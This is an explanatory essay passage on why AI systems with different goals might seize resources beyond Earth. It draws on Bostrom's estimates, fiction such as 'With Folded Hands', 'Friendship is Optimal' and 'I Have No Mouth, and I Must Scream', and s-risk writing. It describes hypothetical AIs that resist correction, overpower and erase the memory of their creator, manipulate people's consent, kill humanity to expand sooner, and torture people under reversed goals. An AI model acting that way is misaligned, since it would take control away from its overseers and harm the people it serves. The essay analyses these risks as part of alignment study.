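An AI might instead have the goal of doing what somebody wants, in which case it would need whatever resources that person's wishes required. A woman who wants a clean kitchen and help with her taxes gives her AI no reason to leave Earth. If she wants to know what orbits every star in the galaxy, it has to send probes, and if she wants as many descendants as possible, it takes on an aggregative goal from her. It may also be unclear whom the AI serves. If its goal is to do what "my owner" wants, then when the owner dies, that description might come to refer to an heir who wants much more.

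The AI might also be able to change what its owner wants. It has a reason to make her wish for more if its goal is to fulfil as many wishes as possible, and for less if its goal is to leave no wish unfulfilled.

In Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (*Astounding Science Fiction*, 1947), machines follow a Prime Directive "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". Sledge, a scientist whose discovery helped devastate the planet Wing IV in a war, builds them there to save people from themselves. The machines do every job and remove every danger, until people have nothing left to do. They take away a boy's football and his mother's needles. They stop her eating sweets because being even slightly overweight shortens life, and they operate on the brains of people who stay unhappy.

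The machines have spread widely by the time the story begins. They arrive as freight in the town of Two Rivers, 109 light years from Wing IV, and one of them tells the local android dealer that they have already ended human unhappiness on many other planets. They offer households free trials and ask people to sign over their property.

The full text, reprinted in Sam Moskowitz's anthology *Doorway Into Time*, explains why the machines don't stay at home. Their directive covers all people, not just those on Wing IV, so after rebuilding that planet they set out for the others. Sledge, who was pleased at first, later says that they are trying to carry the directive "to every human planet", but people had already settled those planets. The machines never create people to have more of them to serve, and nothing in the directive seems to call for it. The group they serve can grow, but they have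 no reason to enlarge it, so they need to go only as far as people have gone.

The machines also have instrumental reasons to act beyond Wing IV. One central brain there controls all of them, and after a man tries to kill Sledge, they decide to move the planet's entire population to other worlds. Eventually they let nobody come within three light years of the brain. They also need fuel, because their power plants run on a limited supply of heavy metals. They secretly let Sledge finish a weapon meant to destroy them because its new way of releasing energy will give them unlimited power. One of them then tells him that they can serve people forever, "on every world of every star".

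However, they are not very obedient servants. When Sledge tries to change the directive, they overpower him, and they later erase his memory of inventing them. Because they put protection ahead of obedience, they reduce people's appetites to what they consider safe instead of taking them on. A more obedient machine might have let people keep their freedom, but it would also have needed enough resources for whatever they chose to do.

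### How many minds could Earth hold?

An AI with an aggregative goal that counts only minds on Earth would eventually be unable to add more. It would probably run into a limit on heat before it ran out of room, because it could build upwards and downwards. Brains and computers turn the energy they use into heat, and a planet loses nearly all its heat by radiating it into space. The figures that follow are a rough calculation from standard physical values, not a published estimate.

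Earth radiates an average of about 240 watts per square metre, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts over its whole surface of about 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres. Nearly all of this energy arrived as sunlight. If an AI shaded the whole planet, it could use that much power to run minds without making Earth hotter. A human brain uses about 20 watts, so at that rate Earth could support about 6 × 10¹⁵ minds, or 750,000 for each person alive today.

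Far fewer biological people would fit, because they also need food. A human body gives off about 100 watts, and crops turn only around one per cent of the light they receive into food. So each person would need about 10,000 watts of light, which limits the population to about 12 trillion.

Digital minds might be able to run on a much hotter planet. The heat a planet radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature. Seen from space, Earth radiates like an object at about −18 °C. At about 730 °C, it would radiate roughly 240 times as much heat, so it could support about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ minds at 20 watts each.

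More efficient computers would raise the limit further. At room temperature, erasing one bit of information takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. If a mind had to erase 10¹⁷ bits a second, which is only a guess, it would need at least 0.0003 watts. Earth could then support about 4 × 10²⁰ such minds without getting hotter than it is today. Computers that avoided erasing bits might allow more minds, but the amount of matter would still limit the number. Earth's mass is about 6 × 10²⁴ kilograms, so if each mind needed at least one gram of matter, there could be no more than 6 × 10²⁷ of them.

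These limits differ enormously, but all of them are finite. If the amount each mind can contribute at any moment is also limited, the sum over minds on Earth at that moment has a maximum. Once an AI had reached it, other planets would be useful only as sources of material and fuel for Earth.

The AI might still raise the limit by making Earth bigger. Doubling the planet's radius would give it four times the surface area for losing heat. A goal meant to keep an AI at home would therefore also have to specify how large Earth may become. And if the goal counts everyone who will ever live on Earth, the total grows for as long as minds can live there, which gives the AI a reason to make the planet last.

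## Why would an AI that wants human welfare fill space with human copies?

An AI that counts only minds on Earth eventually runs out of room for more of them. The total goal has no such limit because it adds up the welfare of every human who ever exists anywhere. An AI with that goal might begin by curing diseases and ending poverty. Once today's eight billion people were doing about as well as biology allows, it would look for the next most efficient way to raise the total, which would probably be to create more people.

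Biological people need food and air, and they take about twenty years to grow up. If the AI's goal also counts digital people as human, the AI can add them as fast as it can build computers. Bostrom's *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?* cites a design by the engineer Eric Drexler for a computer the size of a sugar cube, not counting its cooling and power supply, that would carry out 10²¹ instructions a second. The paper's estimates for a human brain range from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations a second, so the cube could run between ten thousand and ten million people.

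The AI could also mass-produce these people as software, like the mass-produced digital minds Shulman and Bostrom write about. Once it had found a person who was very happy and needed few resources to run, it could copy that person's file. Unless its goal placed some value on variety, it would have no reason to make anybody else.

Once Earth was full, the AI would waste energy by leaving stars alone. A star gives off energy whether or not anyone uses it, and energy that has dispersed into space can't run any minds. The AI would also lose whole galaxies by delaying, because the universe's expansion is accelerating and carrying the most distant ones permanently out of reach.

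### How many people could there be?

Bostrom (2003) made this argument about human beings in *Astronomical Waste*. He addressed it mainly to utilitarians, who want as much welfare as possible, and estimated how much welfare is lost while the stars go unused.

Bostrom starts with the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes our own and has roughly 10¹³ stars. A planet-sized computer powered by one star might carry out 10⁴² operations a second. If simulating a brain takes 10¹⁷ operations a second, that computer could simulate 10²⁵ people, and computers across the whole supercluster could simulate 10³⁸. If each life lasts a century, every century of delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives, or about 10²⁹ fewer for each second. He also estimates that with ten billion biological people around each star, the supercluster would hold 10²³ people, and each second of delay would still mean more than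 ten trillion fewer lives.

*Superintelligence* extends the calculation to everything we could reach (the LessWrong post *how big is the cosmic endowment* reprints the passage). Bostrom assumes that no aliens are in the way and that self-copying probes set out at up to 99 per cent of the speed of light. They could reach about 10²⁰ stars. If one star in ten has a planet people could live on, and each of these planets supports a billion people for a billion years, that makes 10³⁵ lives of a century each. People could also live inside huge rotating cylinders in space, which would raise the number much further.

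For digital people, he imagines surrounding each star with solar collectors. The Sun gives off about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, enough for about 10⁴⁷ operations a second if each uses only the minimum energy for erasing a bit. With 10²⁰ stars, each typically shining for about 10¹⁸ seconds, the total is 10⁸⁵ operations. Running one human mind for a hundred years would take about 10²⁷ operations, so this is enough for 10⁵⁸ lives. *Superintelligence 8*, Katja Grace's summary for the reading group on the book, gives both totals as minimums. Newberry's *How many lives does the future hold* also reports 10³⁵ and 10⁵⁸ as "at least" figures.

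The table compares these estimates with the number of people alive today.

| Region and period | Kind of people | Number | Today's eight billion as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virgo Supercluster, at one time | biological | 10²³ | 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Virgo Supercluster, at one time | digital | 10³⁸ | 8 × 10⁻²⁹ |
| Reachable universe, over all time | biological | 10³⁵ | 8 × 10⁻²⁶ |
| Reachable universe, over all time | digital | 10⁵⁸ | 8 × 10⁻⁴⁹ |

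Today's population is about as small a fraction of the largest total as a hundred atoms are of Earth, which contains roughly 10⁵⁰ atoms.

These numbers could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. Effective Altruism Concepts' *number of future people* reports another model of Bostrom's that gives 10³² human lives of normal length. In the comments on the LessWrong post, one reader says we might soon run into the borders of alien civilisations, and another suggests dividing the estimate by about a thousand. Others think 10⁸⁵ operations is far too few. One says that computing takes less energy in a colder universe, so waiting might allow 10³⁰ times as many operations. The same commenter cites an upper limit of about 10¹²⁰ from the physicists Krauss and Starkman.

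The AI's decision to expand hardly depends on which figure is right, since it would want even one more star. But cooling affects when the copies would appear. An AI that wanted the largest possible total might take the stars early, store their energy, and run very few people until space was much colder.

Another commenter distrusts measuring the future in human-like lives, because digital beings might be nothing like us and might not even be separate individuals. That is a fair objection to using 10⁵⁸ to measure the future's value. It applies less to an AI that counts only humans, because that AI would have a reason to make sure the beings it created counted as human.

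Bostrom's argument also assumes that welfare matters equally whenever it occurs, although he thinks the argument still holds with some discounting of the future. If the AI valued welfare one per cent less for each year it had to wait, lives ten thousand years away would be worth almost nothing to it, and it could ignore nearly all of the 10⁵⁸ lives. It would still have a reason to leave, because a probe travelling at half the speed of light would reach the nearest star beyond the Sun in about eight and a half years. Welfare there would count only about eight per cent less than welfare here now.

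### What happens to the people already alive?

Under the total goal, each living person counts the same as anyone else, which gives them very little protection. Bostrom's most cautious estimate is that each second of delay in expanding loses ten trillion potential lives, so eight billion lives are worth less than a thousandth of a second of delay. If killing everyone on Earth would let the AI start expanding one second sooner, killing them would better serve the total goal.

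The AI would also have other uses for the planet. Earth receives about half a billionth of the Sun's light. At the efficiency Bostrom assumes, that light could power more than 10²⁰ digital people, or over ten billion for each person alive today. The AI could build the computers that run them out of the planet itself.

The AI might first scan the people now alive and run them as digital people. But the total goal gives it no reason to favour one person over another who is equally happy and takes the same resources to run. Somebody who has grieved, or who gets bored, would probably take more resources to make happy than a mind the AI had designed to be happy.

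Bostrom warns utilitarians against simply hurrying to colonise space, because whether it happens at all matters far more than when. He estimates that cutting the risk of failure by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. The same reasoning would lead an AI to tolerate people for as long as attacking them put its plans at risk. This would no longer protect them once the AI was powerful enough to attack without that risk.

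Sparing Earth would take very little of the AI's resources. Half a billionth of the light from one star in 10²⁰ is about five parts in 10³⁰ of them. If leaving the planet alone also delayed the AI by a year, then by Bostrom's exchange rate, it would lose no more than about a billionth of the total. An AI with even a slight separate concern for living people might well accept that loss. An AI with only the total goal would take the planet, because a billionth of 10⁵⁸ lives is still 10⁴⁹ lives.

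### The cheapest thing that counts as a happy human

The copies might not be the happier versions of us described so far. Bostrom uses the term "perverse instantiation" for an AI achieving exactly its stated goal in a way its makers never wanted. *Superintelligence 12*, another post from the reading group, gives his example of an AI whose makers ask it to make people smile. The AI alters people's facial muscles or brain chemistry instead of making them happier.

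Such a clever AI would know what its makers meant, but knowing this would give it no reason to do something else, because its goal is to make people smile.

An AI with the goal "make humans happy" could satisfy both "humans" and "happy" using few resources. Bostrom (2014) examines "happy" by imagining an AI that wants as much pleasure as possible. It turns matter into very efficient computers and uses them to run minds in a state of euphoria. To save computation, it leaves out memory, language, the senses and the ability to plan, since pleasure might not require them, and simulates little more than the brain's reward circuits. It simulates even those coarsely, looks up the results of common calculations instead of repeating them, and perhaps lets many minds share most of their machinery. Bostrom calls matter arranged in this way "hedonium".

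That AI doesn't care whether the minds are human. If its goal did require humans, it could leave out only what its definition of a human didn't require. If the definition required a mind that behaved like a person's but not the fine detail of the neurons, the AI could run each mind at 10¹⁴ operations a second, the low estimate for a brain, instead of 10¹⁷. It could then run a thousand times as many people on the same star.

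Its makers could add conditions, but each one would only change which kind of acceptable copy took the fewest resources to run. If they required every person to remember a childhood, the AI could give everyone the same childhood memories, and if they required friends, it could run people in pairs.

Such an AI would therefore fill space with whatever produced the most "human welfare" for the least energy, by its own definition of both words. We might not recognise the result as people, so it is a little misleading to picture space filled with humans. Copies that need less energy wouldn't make the AI more likely to stay home, though, because if it can fit a thousand times as many people around each star, it has more to gain from reaching the next one.

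### *Friendship is Optimal*

*Friendship is Optimal*, by the pseudonymous writer Iceman, is a well-known story on this theme. According to its TV Tropes page, the toy company Hasbro commissions an online game based on its *My Little Pony* cartoons. Hanna, who runs the games studio and is a leading AI expert, builds an AI version of the cartoon's ruler, Princess Celestia. She gives the AI a single drive, to satisfy everybody's values through friendship and ponies, and it must get people's consent for anything it does to them.

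The AI, CelestAI, invites people to emigrate to the game's world by uploading their minds. It needs their consent, but this is a weak safeguard. According to TV Tropes, CelestAI understands human psychology so well, and has so much influence over events, that it could get almost anyone to agree, however reluctant they were at first. People who refuse have to watch civilisation slowly collapse around them.

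Readers disagree about how bad this is. TV Tropes says some needed to be told the story was meant as cosmic horror, not wish fulfilment. A post on the forum of another fictional world, also called *Friendship is Optimal*, says humanity got absurdly lucky compared with everyone else who tinkers with such machines. Most people survive as minds recognisably descended from their earlier selves, and even have their values satisfied.

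Other planets fare worse, because CelestAI harvests all the resources it can find. TV Tropes raises the question of what the worlds with intelligent life went through. "Everybody" in the AI's drive evidently doesn't include their inhabitants. A drive that sounds generous to all can therefore be deadly to anyone its definition of "everybody" excludes, and the more resources the AI wants for those it includes, the more outsiders it will reach.

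The story is only an indirect example of the copying argument, because CelestAI's goal is to satisfy values, and it could use more computers for that without creating any new humans. Like an AI with an uncapped goal about a fixed group, it could give the people it had already uploaded longer lives or more elaborate worlds.

CelestAI is also fictional. *Friendship is Optimal is Science Fiction* (2023), a post on the site that hosts the story, objects that no existing AI resembles CelestAI, because nobody builds AI systems by giving them a verbal goal to maximise. That objection is relevant to whether someone could build such an AI by accident, but not to what the AI would do if someone built one.

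### Is there plenty to go around?

An AI might stop wanting more resources long before it had used every star. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls the resources that humanity could eventually reach the "cosmic endowment". He argues that we don't need to choose an AI's values perfectly, partly because this endowment is so large that there is "plenty to go around" even if some is wasted. Katja Grace, discussing this passage in the reading group, replied that this is true under some plausible values and false under others. If welfare adds up across people and each person gets less and less from additional resources, she wrote, we should create more people, and then there is not so much to go around.

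One might expect an AI that wants human welfare to have little use for a second galaxy, since extra resources seem to do little for someone who already has plenty. *Astronomical Waste* mentions, for example, that Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically happier than many people with far less money.

A small example shows why this doesn't follow. Suppose an AI can divide a hundred units of resources as it likes, and a person with *r* units has a welfare of √*r* − 1. A person's welfare is then 0 with one unit, 1 with four units, and only 9 with all hundred.

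| People | Units each | Welfare each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 | 25 | 4 | 16 |
| 25 | 4 | 1 | 25 |
| 100 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The AI does best with 25 people. Making one person rich wastes most of the resources, and with a hundred people, each person's welfare is zero. If the AI gets another hundred units, it gains most by giving them to 25 new people and leaving the first 25 as they are, which doubles total welfare to 50. Total welfare grows in proportion to the AI's resources, even though each person's gains from extra resources shrink quickly.

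Grace is right, then, about an AI with the total goal. Because extra resources improve a person's life less and less, the AI eventually does better by creating new people than by enriching the ones it has. It could have more resources than it can use only if it couldn't create more people to share them.

Bostrom's remark still holds for his purpose, even on the total view. Wasting one per cent of the endowment would mean 10⁵⁶ fewer lives, which is still only one per cent of the total. A utilitarian should accept the waste if doing so made a good outcome two percentage points more likely. But Bostrom can't infer from the size of the endowment that an AI with these values would leave any of it unused.

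Returns might diminish across a population as well as within each person. Bostrom considers the possibility that diversity is part of what makes a population good, in which case each additional person might add less value than the one before. He replies that his conclusion holds as long as a significant part of the value still adds up across people. An AI that valued variety would presumably make different people instead of copies of one person, but it would need just as many stars.

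### People might expand for the same reasons

This reasoning doesn't require the AI to be misaligned. Bostrom's essay is advice to humans, and he thinks it applies to many people who aren't utilitarians. Someone might value close relationships, noble character or the appreciation of beauty, and there could be more of each if more people lived in more places. Bostrom and colleagues also say that a good policy on superintelligent AI shouldn't squander opportunities such as the use of astronomical resources, which they expect self-replicating spacecraft to make accessible.

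So a civilisation that got exactly the AI it wanted might also spread to every star it could reach. If astronomers found a galaxy with solar collectors around most of its stars, they would know somebody had a use for a great deal of energy. They couldn't tell from the collectors alone whether the builders were happy and free, or an AI had killed its makers and was running a single blissful minute of somebody's life over and over.

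A person who held the total view and had the same power would face the same calculation about Earth's eight billion people. Most people who find that view attractive also believe that killing is wrong or that promises matter, so they wouldn't take Earth apart to gain a fraction of a second. Those beliefs would matter enormously to everyone on the planet, but they might barely change how many other stars such a person would want.

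## Would an AI that wants humans to suffer need more than one planet?

Whether an AI that wanted humans to suffer would need more than one planet depends on whose suffering it wanted and whether any amount would be enough. It might take every star it could reach to make room for more humans, just as an AI that wanted humans to be happy might. Or it could have everything it needed in a small part of one planet.

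In Harlan Ellison's short story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), the United States, the Soviet Union and China each build a huge underground computer to run a world war. The American computer becomes conscious, absorbs the other two, names itself AM, and kills everyone on Earth except five people. It tortures those five for 109 years without letting them age or kill themselves. Then they discover that AM can't stop them from killing one another, and soon only the narrator, Ted, is left. AM can't bring the others back, and it turns Ted into a soft, slow blob and distorts his sense of time to make him suffer more.

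In a speech quoted in Scientific American's *Neuroscience in Fiction*, AM says that covering its 387.44 million miles of circuits with the word "hate" would not express a billionth of what it feels for humans. But it doesn't act as if it wants as many victims as possible. An AI with that goal would have had a reason to keep billions of people alive to torture. After losing four of its last five victims, it would have tried to make new ones, whereas AM turns all its rage on Ted, the survivor.

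AM couldn't leave Earth. Ellison thought of it as trapped in its own machinery, which is partly why it wants revenge. But even with a fleet of spaceships, an AI with AM's aims might have little use for other stars. Five human bodies give off only about 500 watts in total, and one planet could supply far more power than that.

### Four kinds of harmful goal

Suppose an AI wants revenge on the ten engineers who built it. If it wants each of them to suffer for ten years, its goal is satiable and it has nothing left to do once that time is up, whereas if it wants them to suffer as much as possible, it never finishes.

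AM also never seems satisfied with how much its five victims have suffered. An AI like AM has to keep its victims alive, and it can use more resources whenever they make the suffering worse or longer. It gains nothing from a sixth victim. Copies could change this, just as they could for an AI that protects people. If the AI counts a copy of Ted as Ted, it could use more resources to make and torture a trillion copies of him.

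If an AI's goal is that no offence goes unpunished, causing more crime wouldn't help. But an AI that wanted as much deserved punishment as possible would have a reason to create people and tempt them into crime.

Who counts as an offender also matters. David Althaus, who studies how fanaticism could do lasting harm, writes that fanatics may think it good to make "wrongdoers" suffer terribly, and that these may include everyone who doesn't share their ideology. An AI that defined wrongdoers this broadly would punish nearly everybody. If people had settled other planets, it would follow them there, as Williamson's machines do, but uninhabited planets would have nobody for it to punish.

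An AI with an aggregative goal, which adds up the suffering of everyone who ever exists, including simulated people, would want the most resources. It could simulate the worst minute of somebody's life over and over on as many computers as it could build. Space could hold so many minds that today's eight billion people would hardly matter to it.

### What happens when a goal's sign is reversed

An AI might acquire a harmful goal because somebody made a mistake with a good one. Suppose its makers want it to maximize some number *V*, but someone accidentally adds a minus sign. It will then maximize −*V*, which means minimizing *V*.

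This can turn a satiable goal into one that no amount of resources satisfies. Reversed, the capped goal from earlier, which counts each person's welfare *w*ᵢ only up to a cap *c*, becomes

−*V* = −Σ min(*w*ᵢ, *c*), for every person *i* in *F*

As before, let *F* be today's eight billion people and let the cap be 100. When everyone is at 100, −*V* is at its minimum, −800 billion. If everyone's welfare falls to −100, −*V* rises to 800 billion, and at −1,000 each it reaches 8,000 billion. The formula puts no limit on how much a bad life can count, because it caps welfare only from above.

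If the AI gains another star, with enough energy to change everyone's welfare by 10 points, making the same eight billion people 10 points worse off adds 80 billion to −*V*. Creating another eight billion people and torturing them adds nothing, because they aren't in *F*. So this AI wants the people in *F* to suffer more intensely or for longer, and has no reason to create new victims.

Biology might limit how much a person can suffer. If no human life could go below −1,000, −*V* could never exceed 8,000 billion, and the AI might reach that on Earth. But it could avoid this limit by altering its victims, as AM alters Ted's sense of time, or by turning them into faster digital minds.

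The worst outcome for any goal is the best outcome for the reverse of that goal. The table is based on the assumption that a life can always get worse.

| Original goal | Kind | What the reversed goal favours | Kind when reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum over today's eight billion, cap of 100 each | satiable | making the same people's lives worse | neither satiable nor aggregative |
| Sum over everyone, no cap | aggregative | creating miserable people | aggregative |
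| Sum over everyone, cap of 0 each | satiable | creating miserable people | aggregative |
| Sum over everyone, bad lives counting as 0 | aggregative | leaving nobody with a good life | satiable |
| Welfare of the worst-off person, cap of 100 | satiable | making one life as bad as possible | neither satiable nor aggregative |

The goal with a cap of zero changes most when its sign is reversed. An AI that only wants nobody to have a bad life has no reason to create anyone, but with the sign reversed, it has a reason to fill space with people who have bad lives.

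On his site Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik explains why reversing some AI goals would be much worse than reversing others. Most futures contain very few paperclips, so if an AI meant to make paperclips prevented them instead, few would be lost. Suffering is also rare compared with how much there could be, so an AI that prevents it can improve things only a little, while one that creates it can make them enormously worse. In Tomasik's illustration, the future would otherwise contain a millionth of the suffering it could. Giving an AI the goal of preventing suffering would then do more expected harm than good if the chance of the goal being reversed were above one in a million. Tomasik calls this calculation simplistic.

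It would help if the designers of the capped goal set a floor by counting any life below 0 as 0, because the reversed AI could then do no better than bring everyone down to 0. But *w*ᵢ measures a whole life, so the AI could bring someone with forty good years behind them down to 0 only by making them suffer enough to cancel those years. If the goal counted only welfare from now on, the AI could reach 0 by killing everyone.

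In *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky proposes a more general precaution. He defines a hyperexistential risk as an AI whose outcome would be worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. An AI with a complete description of human values also has the information needed to find the outcomes humans would hate most. He would therefore rather not give early AIs any description of what is worse than death. If their trainers put the same "bad" label on death and torture, reversing the goal wouldn't single out torture.

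He also considers having the designers add a decoy clause, under which the worst possible thing is a piece of paper with a certain meaningless number on it. An AI with a reversed sign would then cover the universe with these papers, which would use every star but hurt nobody further. But an AI with the correct sign would see that the clause was the only likely cause of such papers, so it would have a reason to leave the clause out of any successor it built.

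One can take the problem seriously without believing in a literal stray minus sign. Tomasik calls that case a toy example and thinks error-correcting memory could guard against a chance flip in the hardware. He worries slightly more about human slips. In 2016, an aide on Hillary Clinton's campaign told a colleague that a hackers' email was "legitimate", and later said he had meant "illegitimate". The hackers got into the campaign chairman's account, and the error did more harm than a gibberish reply would have.

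### Near misses and spite

Another mistake is to get human values slightly wrong. Tomasik imagines an AI that tries to fill space with happy minds but slightly misunderstands happiness, and so creates vast numbers of minds with depression or other mental illnesses. An AI with the total goal would repeat this mistake around every star, while one that looked after only today's eight billion people could make at most eight billion people ill.

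He points out that the risk of such a near miss should be almost zero if nobody tries to give AIs human values, and zero if somebody succeeds perfectly. It is highest somewhere in between, so more work on the problem could at first increase this risk.

Human values have included tolerance for pain. Sotala and Gloor (2017) note in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* that some people in Victorian London opposed anaesthetics in childbirth because the drugs might cause improper dreams. An AI that gave too much weight to attitudes like this could accept great suffering for the sake of something hardly anyone now cares about.

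AIs might also learn spite. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, Center on Long-Term Risk, 2023) defines it as wanting, for its own sake, to frustrate what others want, at least under some conditions. Spite can be directed at everyone, at a particular group, or at those who seem to have done wrong. A spiteful AI needn't want anyone to feel pain. If it had a grudge against the people now alive, it could frustrate most of their wishes by killing them, and would then have no use for another planet.

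Training could encourage spite in several ways. If developers keep only the highest scorer among competing AIs, an AI can win by hurting the others. Spite can also work as a threat, because opponents may give in to an AI that seems willing to fight even when fighting would hurt it too. An AI that imitates people might copy their habit of retaliating even when it does them no good.

A useful readiness to punish might also become excessive. Suppose several AIs cooperate in training because each would punish a betrayal forever. None betrays the others, so the punishment never happens, and training never corrects how harsh it would be.

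### Suffering as an aim and as a by-product

An AI could cause enormous suffering without wanting any. Baumann (2018), in *A typology of s-risks*, distinguishes "agential" risks, in which somebody intends harm, from "incidental" ones, in which harm is a side effect of pursuing another goal efficiently. His example of an incidental harm is factory farming, which aims to produce cheap food, but the cheapest methods make the animals suffer.

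Sotala and Gloor describe similar side effects of AI. An AI might build worker robots that feel pain because pain controls behaviour effectively. It might simulate conscious people to study human psychology and delete them afterwards. It could also simulate the evolution of life to estimate where the Great Filter lies, and so repeat the suffering of wild animals. An AI that cares only about humans might do any of this to other minds and give their suffering no weight.

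How much suffering an AI causes in this way depends on how many resources its main goal needs. Sotala and Gloor give the example of a utilitarian AI that wants to colonise space quickly because every delay means fewer future lives. It might use robots that suffer if designing painless ones would take longer. Such an AI could cause suffering in every galaxy it reached, even though it would prefer to cause none. An AI like AM, which wants suffering for its own sake, might never leave Earth.

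The colonising AI would switch to painless robots if they took no more time or resources to build, but AM would have no interest in a painless alternative. Tomasik expects much less suffering per unit of resources when suffering is only a by-product, because nothing is trying to maximise it.

Threats don't fit neatly into either category. An AI in conflict with another AI that hates suffering might torture simulated people to make its opponent give in. It would cause the suffering on purpose but only as a means, so it would have no reason to continue once its opponent gave in. Creating new victims would also be pointless if the opponent cared only about people already alive.

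### How likely is any of this?

Sotala and Gloor define a suffering risk, or s-risk, as a risk of severe suffering on an astronomical scale, vastly more than all the suffering on Earth so far. They judge such risks about as probable as human extinction, but give no number for either. Their judgement covers suffering that arises as a by-product or from human cruelty or ruthless economic competition, as well as suffering caused by AIs that want it, so it isn't an estimate of how likely an AI like AM is.

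An AI could cause suffering on that scale without leaving Earth. If it tortured eight billion people for a million years, they would endure a total of 8 × 10¹⁵ years of suffering. The roughly 110 billion people who have ever lived, at forty years each, have lived about 4 × 10¹² years in total, whether suffering or not. The definition also counts animal suffering, so a million years might not be long enough, but the AI could continue for longer.

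Yudkowsky thinks most simple goals would lead an AI to rearrange the universe in a way that merely kills us, and only a few would lead to something worse, like the outcome Ellison describes. He still wants designers to stay far away from those few goals, because even a tiny chance of ending up with one is so bad. Baumann hopes that sadism will be "quite rare" and deliberately leaves open how likely each kind of risk is.

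According to Sotala and Gloor, Carl Shulman argues for optimism on the grounds that more people want to create happiness than suffering. If both take the same energy to produce, even a weak bias towards kindness could leave the universe with more happiness than suffering. There could still be a vast amount of suffering, and the argument gives little comfort if a single cruel AI controls everything.

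According to Macé and colleagues, people rarely want to harm others unconditionally, but the desire to punish wrongdoers is found everywhere. If AIs learn cruelty from us, they may be more likely to bear grudges than to want as many victims as possible. A grudge against particular people gives an AI no reason to create more victims. But people often take far more revenge than deterrence requires, and an AI whose grudge had no limit could still use other stars to make its victims suffer more.

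## If the goal can be met on Earth, would the AI still leave?

An AI that cares only about Earth might still want energy or materials from other stars, just as someone who cares only about her own house may want timber from a distant forest. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, give a simple mathematical model of an agent that can take resources from places whose condition doesn't matter to it. They were mainly worried about an AI that doesn't care what happens where people live. They don't discuss one that cares only about Earth, but their theorems can be applied to it too.

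### When an agent takes what it doesn't value

In the model, the universe consists of separate regions, each in some state. At every step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and chooses an action in each. A resource is anything that makes further actions possible, so a technology counts as well as energy or matter. Some actions use up resources and others produce more. After a finite number of steps everything stops, and the agent's score is the sum of the values it gives to the regions' final states:

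*U* = Σ *U*ᵢ(*s*ᵢ), for every region *i*

Here *s*ᵢ is the final state of region *i*, and *U*ᵢ is the value the agent gives to that state. The agent follows whichever possible strategy produces the highest *U*.

An agent is "indifferent" to a region if *U*ᵢ is the same whatever state the region ends up in. A "cheap lunch" is a way of acting in a region that returns all the resources it borrows and at some point yields something extra. The paper gives the example of solar panels, which take energy to build but later collect more than was used to build them.

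Theorem 1 shows when an agent may take resources from a region to which it is indifferent. Suppose the agent has a best strategy, and the region contains a cheap lunch that borrows only resources the strategy leaves idle. Then at least one best strategy takes resources from that region, because adding the lunch to the original strategy changes nothing the agent cares about and so leaves the score the same.

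Theorem 2 is about what an agent must do. Let *u* be the best score it can get without any resources from the region. If the cheap lunch would pay for a strategy that scores more than *u*, then every best strategy takes resources from the region. (A third theorem covers an agent that cares about the region a little. It still takes the resources if the gain elsewhere is larger than anything it could lose there.)

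For an AI that values only Earth, the rest of the universe is a region of indifference. If Earth can't supply everything its goal needs and space can, Theorem 2 applies and the AI has to leave. If Earth can supply everything, no strategy beats *u*, and Theorem 2 doesn't apply. Theorem 1 still applies, so the AI would lose nothing by either taking the stars or leaving them alone.

### A universe of 108 bits

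Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate their theorems with a toy universe of bits, each of which is a 1, a 0 or an X (disorder). The agent can burn a 1 or a 0, which gives it one unit of energy and permanently turns the bit into an X. It can also spend one unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1. Its score is the number of 1s, weighted by how much it cares about each region.

All their regions are the same size, but suppose Earth has 8 bits and space has 100. Three of Earth's bits are 0s. The agent scores a point for each 1 on Earth and nothing for anything in space.

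| Energy taken from space | Best possible score |
|---|---|
| 0 units | 6 |
| 1 unit | 7 |
| 2 units | 7 |
| 3 units | 8 |
| 4 to 100 units | 8 |

With no energy from space, the agent can burn one of the wrong bits and use the energy to correct another, which leaves it with six 1s. To get all eight, it needs three units of energy from space, so by Theorem 2 every best strategy takes something from space. But taking more than three units gains it nothing.

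In the paper's example, the agent burns all or all but one of the bits in the region it doesn't care about. It can always use more energy because the other regions contain at least as many wrong bits as this region has bits. The Earth agent has only three wrong bits and a hundred bits of fuel, so it can correct them all with plenty of fuel left.

It might still burn more than three bits, since any number from 3 to 100 gets the same score, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares leave open which of several equally good strategies an agent picks. If it picked one of these 98 amounts at random, it would almost certainly burn more than it needed to.

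Even a tiny benefit from each extra unit would break this tie and lead the agent to burn all of space, while a tiny drawback would make it stop at three. The model is so simple that it has few such benefits or drawbacks. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that their agent is more or less omniscient, so it is never unsure whether a bit is really a 1. The regions affect each other only through the agent's resources, so nothing can arrive from space and damage Earth. The universe also stops after the last step, so the agent never has to maintain its eight bits afterward.

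### Never quite certain

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, imagines an AI whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. It makes them, but there is a small chance that it miscounted or that one is faulty, so it checks. Each check helps less than the one before, but as long as the AI has nothing better to do, it will keep checking and acquiring resources for more checks.

In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone*, on their book's website, If Anyone Builds It, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the same point about an AI that wants to paint one particular car red. The AI could always spend more energy making sure the car was red. It could also build defences around the car so that nobody could ever paint it blue.

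In these examples, uncertainty turns a satiable goal into one that is only bounded. The 32 paperclips need only a few metres of wire. But an agent that maximises expected value raises the probability that they exist, and it can keep bringing that probability closer to 1 without reaching it.

But Bostrom's example applies only if acquiring more resources has no relevant downside. Suppose the AI starts with a one in a thousand chance of having made a mistake, and each round of tests divides that chance by ten. Suppose also that expanding into space has a one in 10²⁰ chance of causing the loss of the paperclips. The eighteenth round of tests would reduce the chance of a mistake by less than that, so if that round required expansion, the AI would do better to stop testing.

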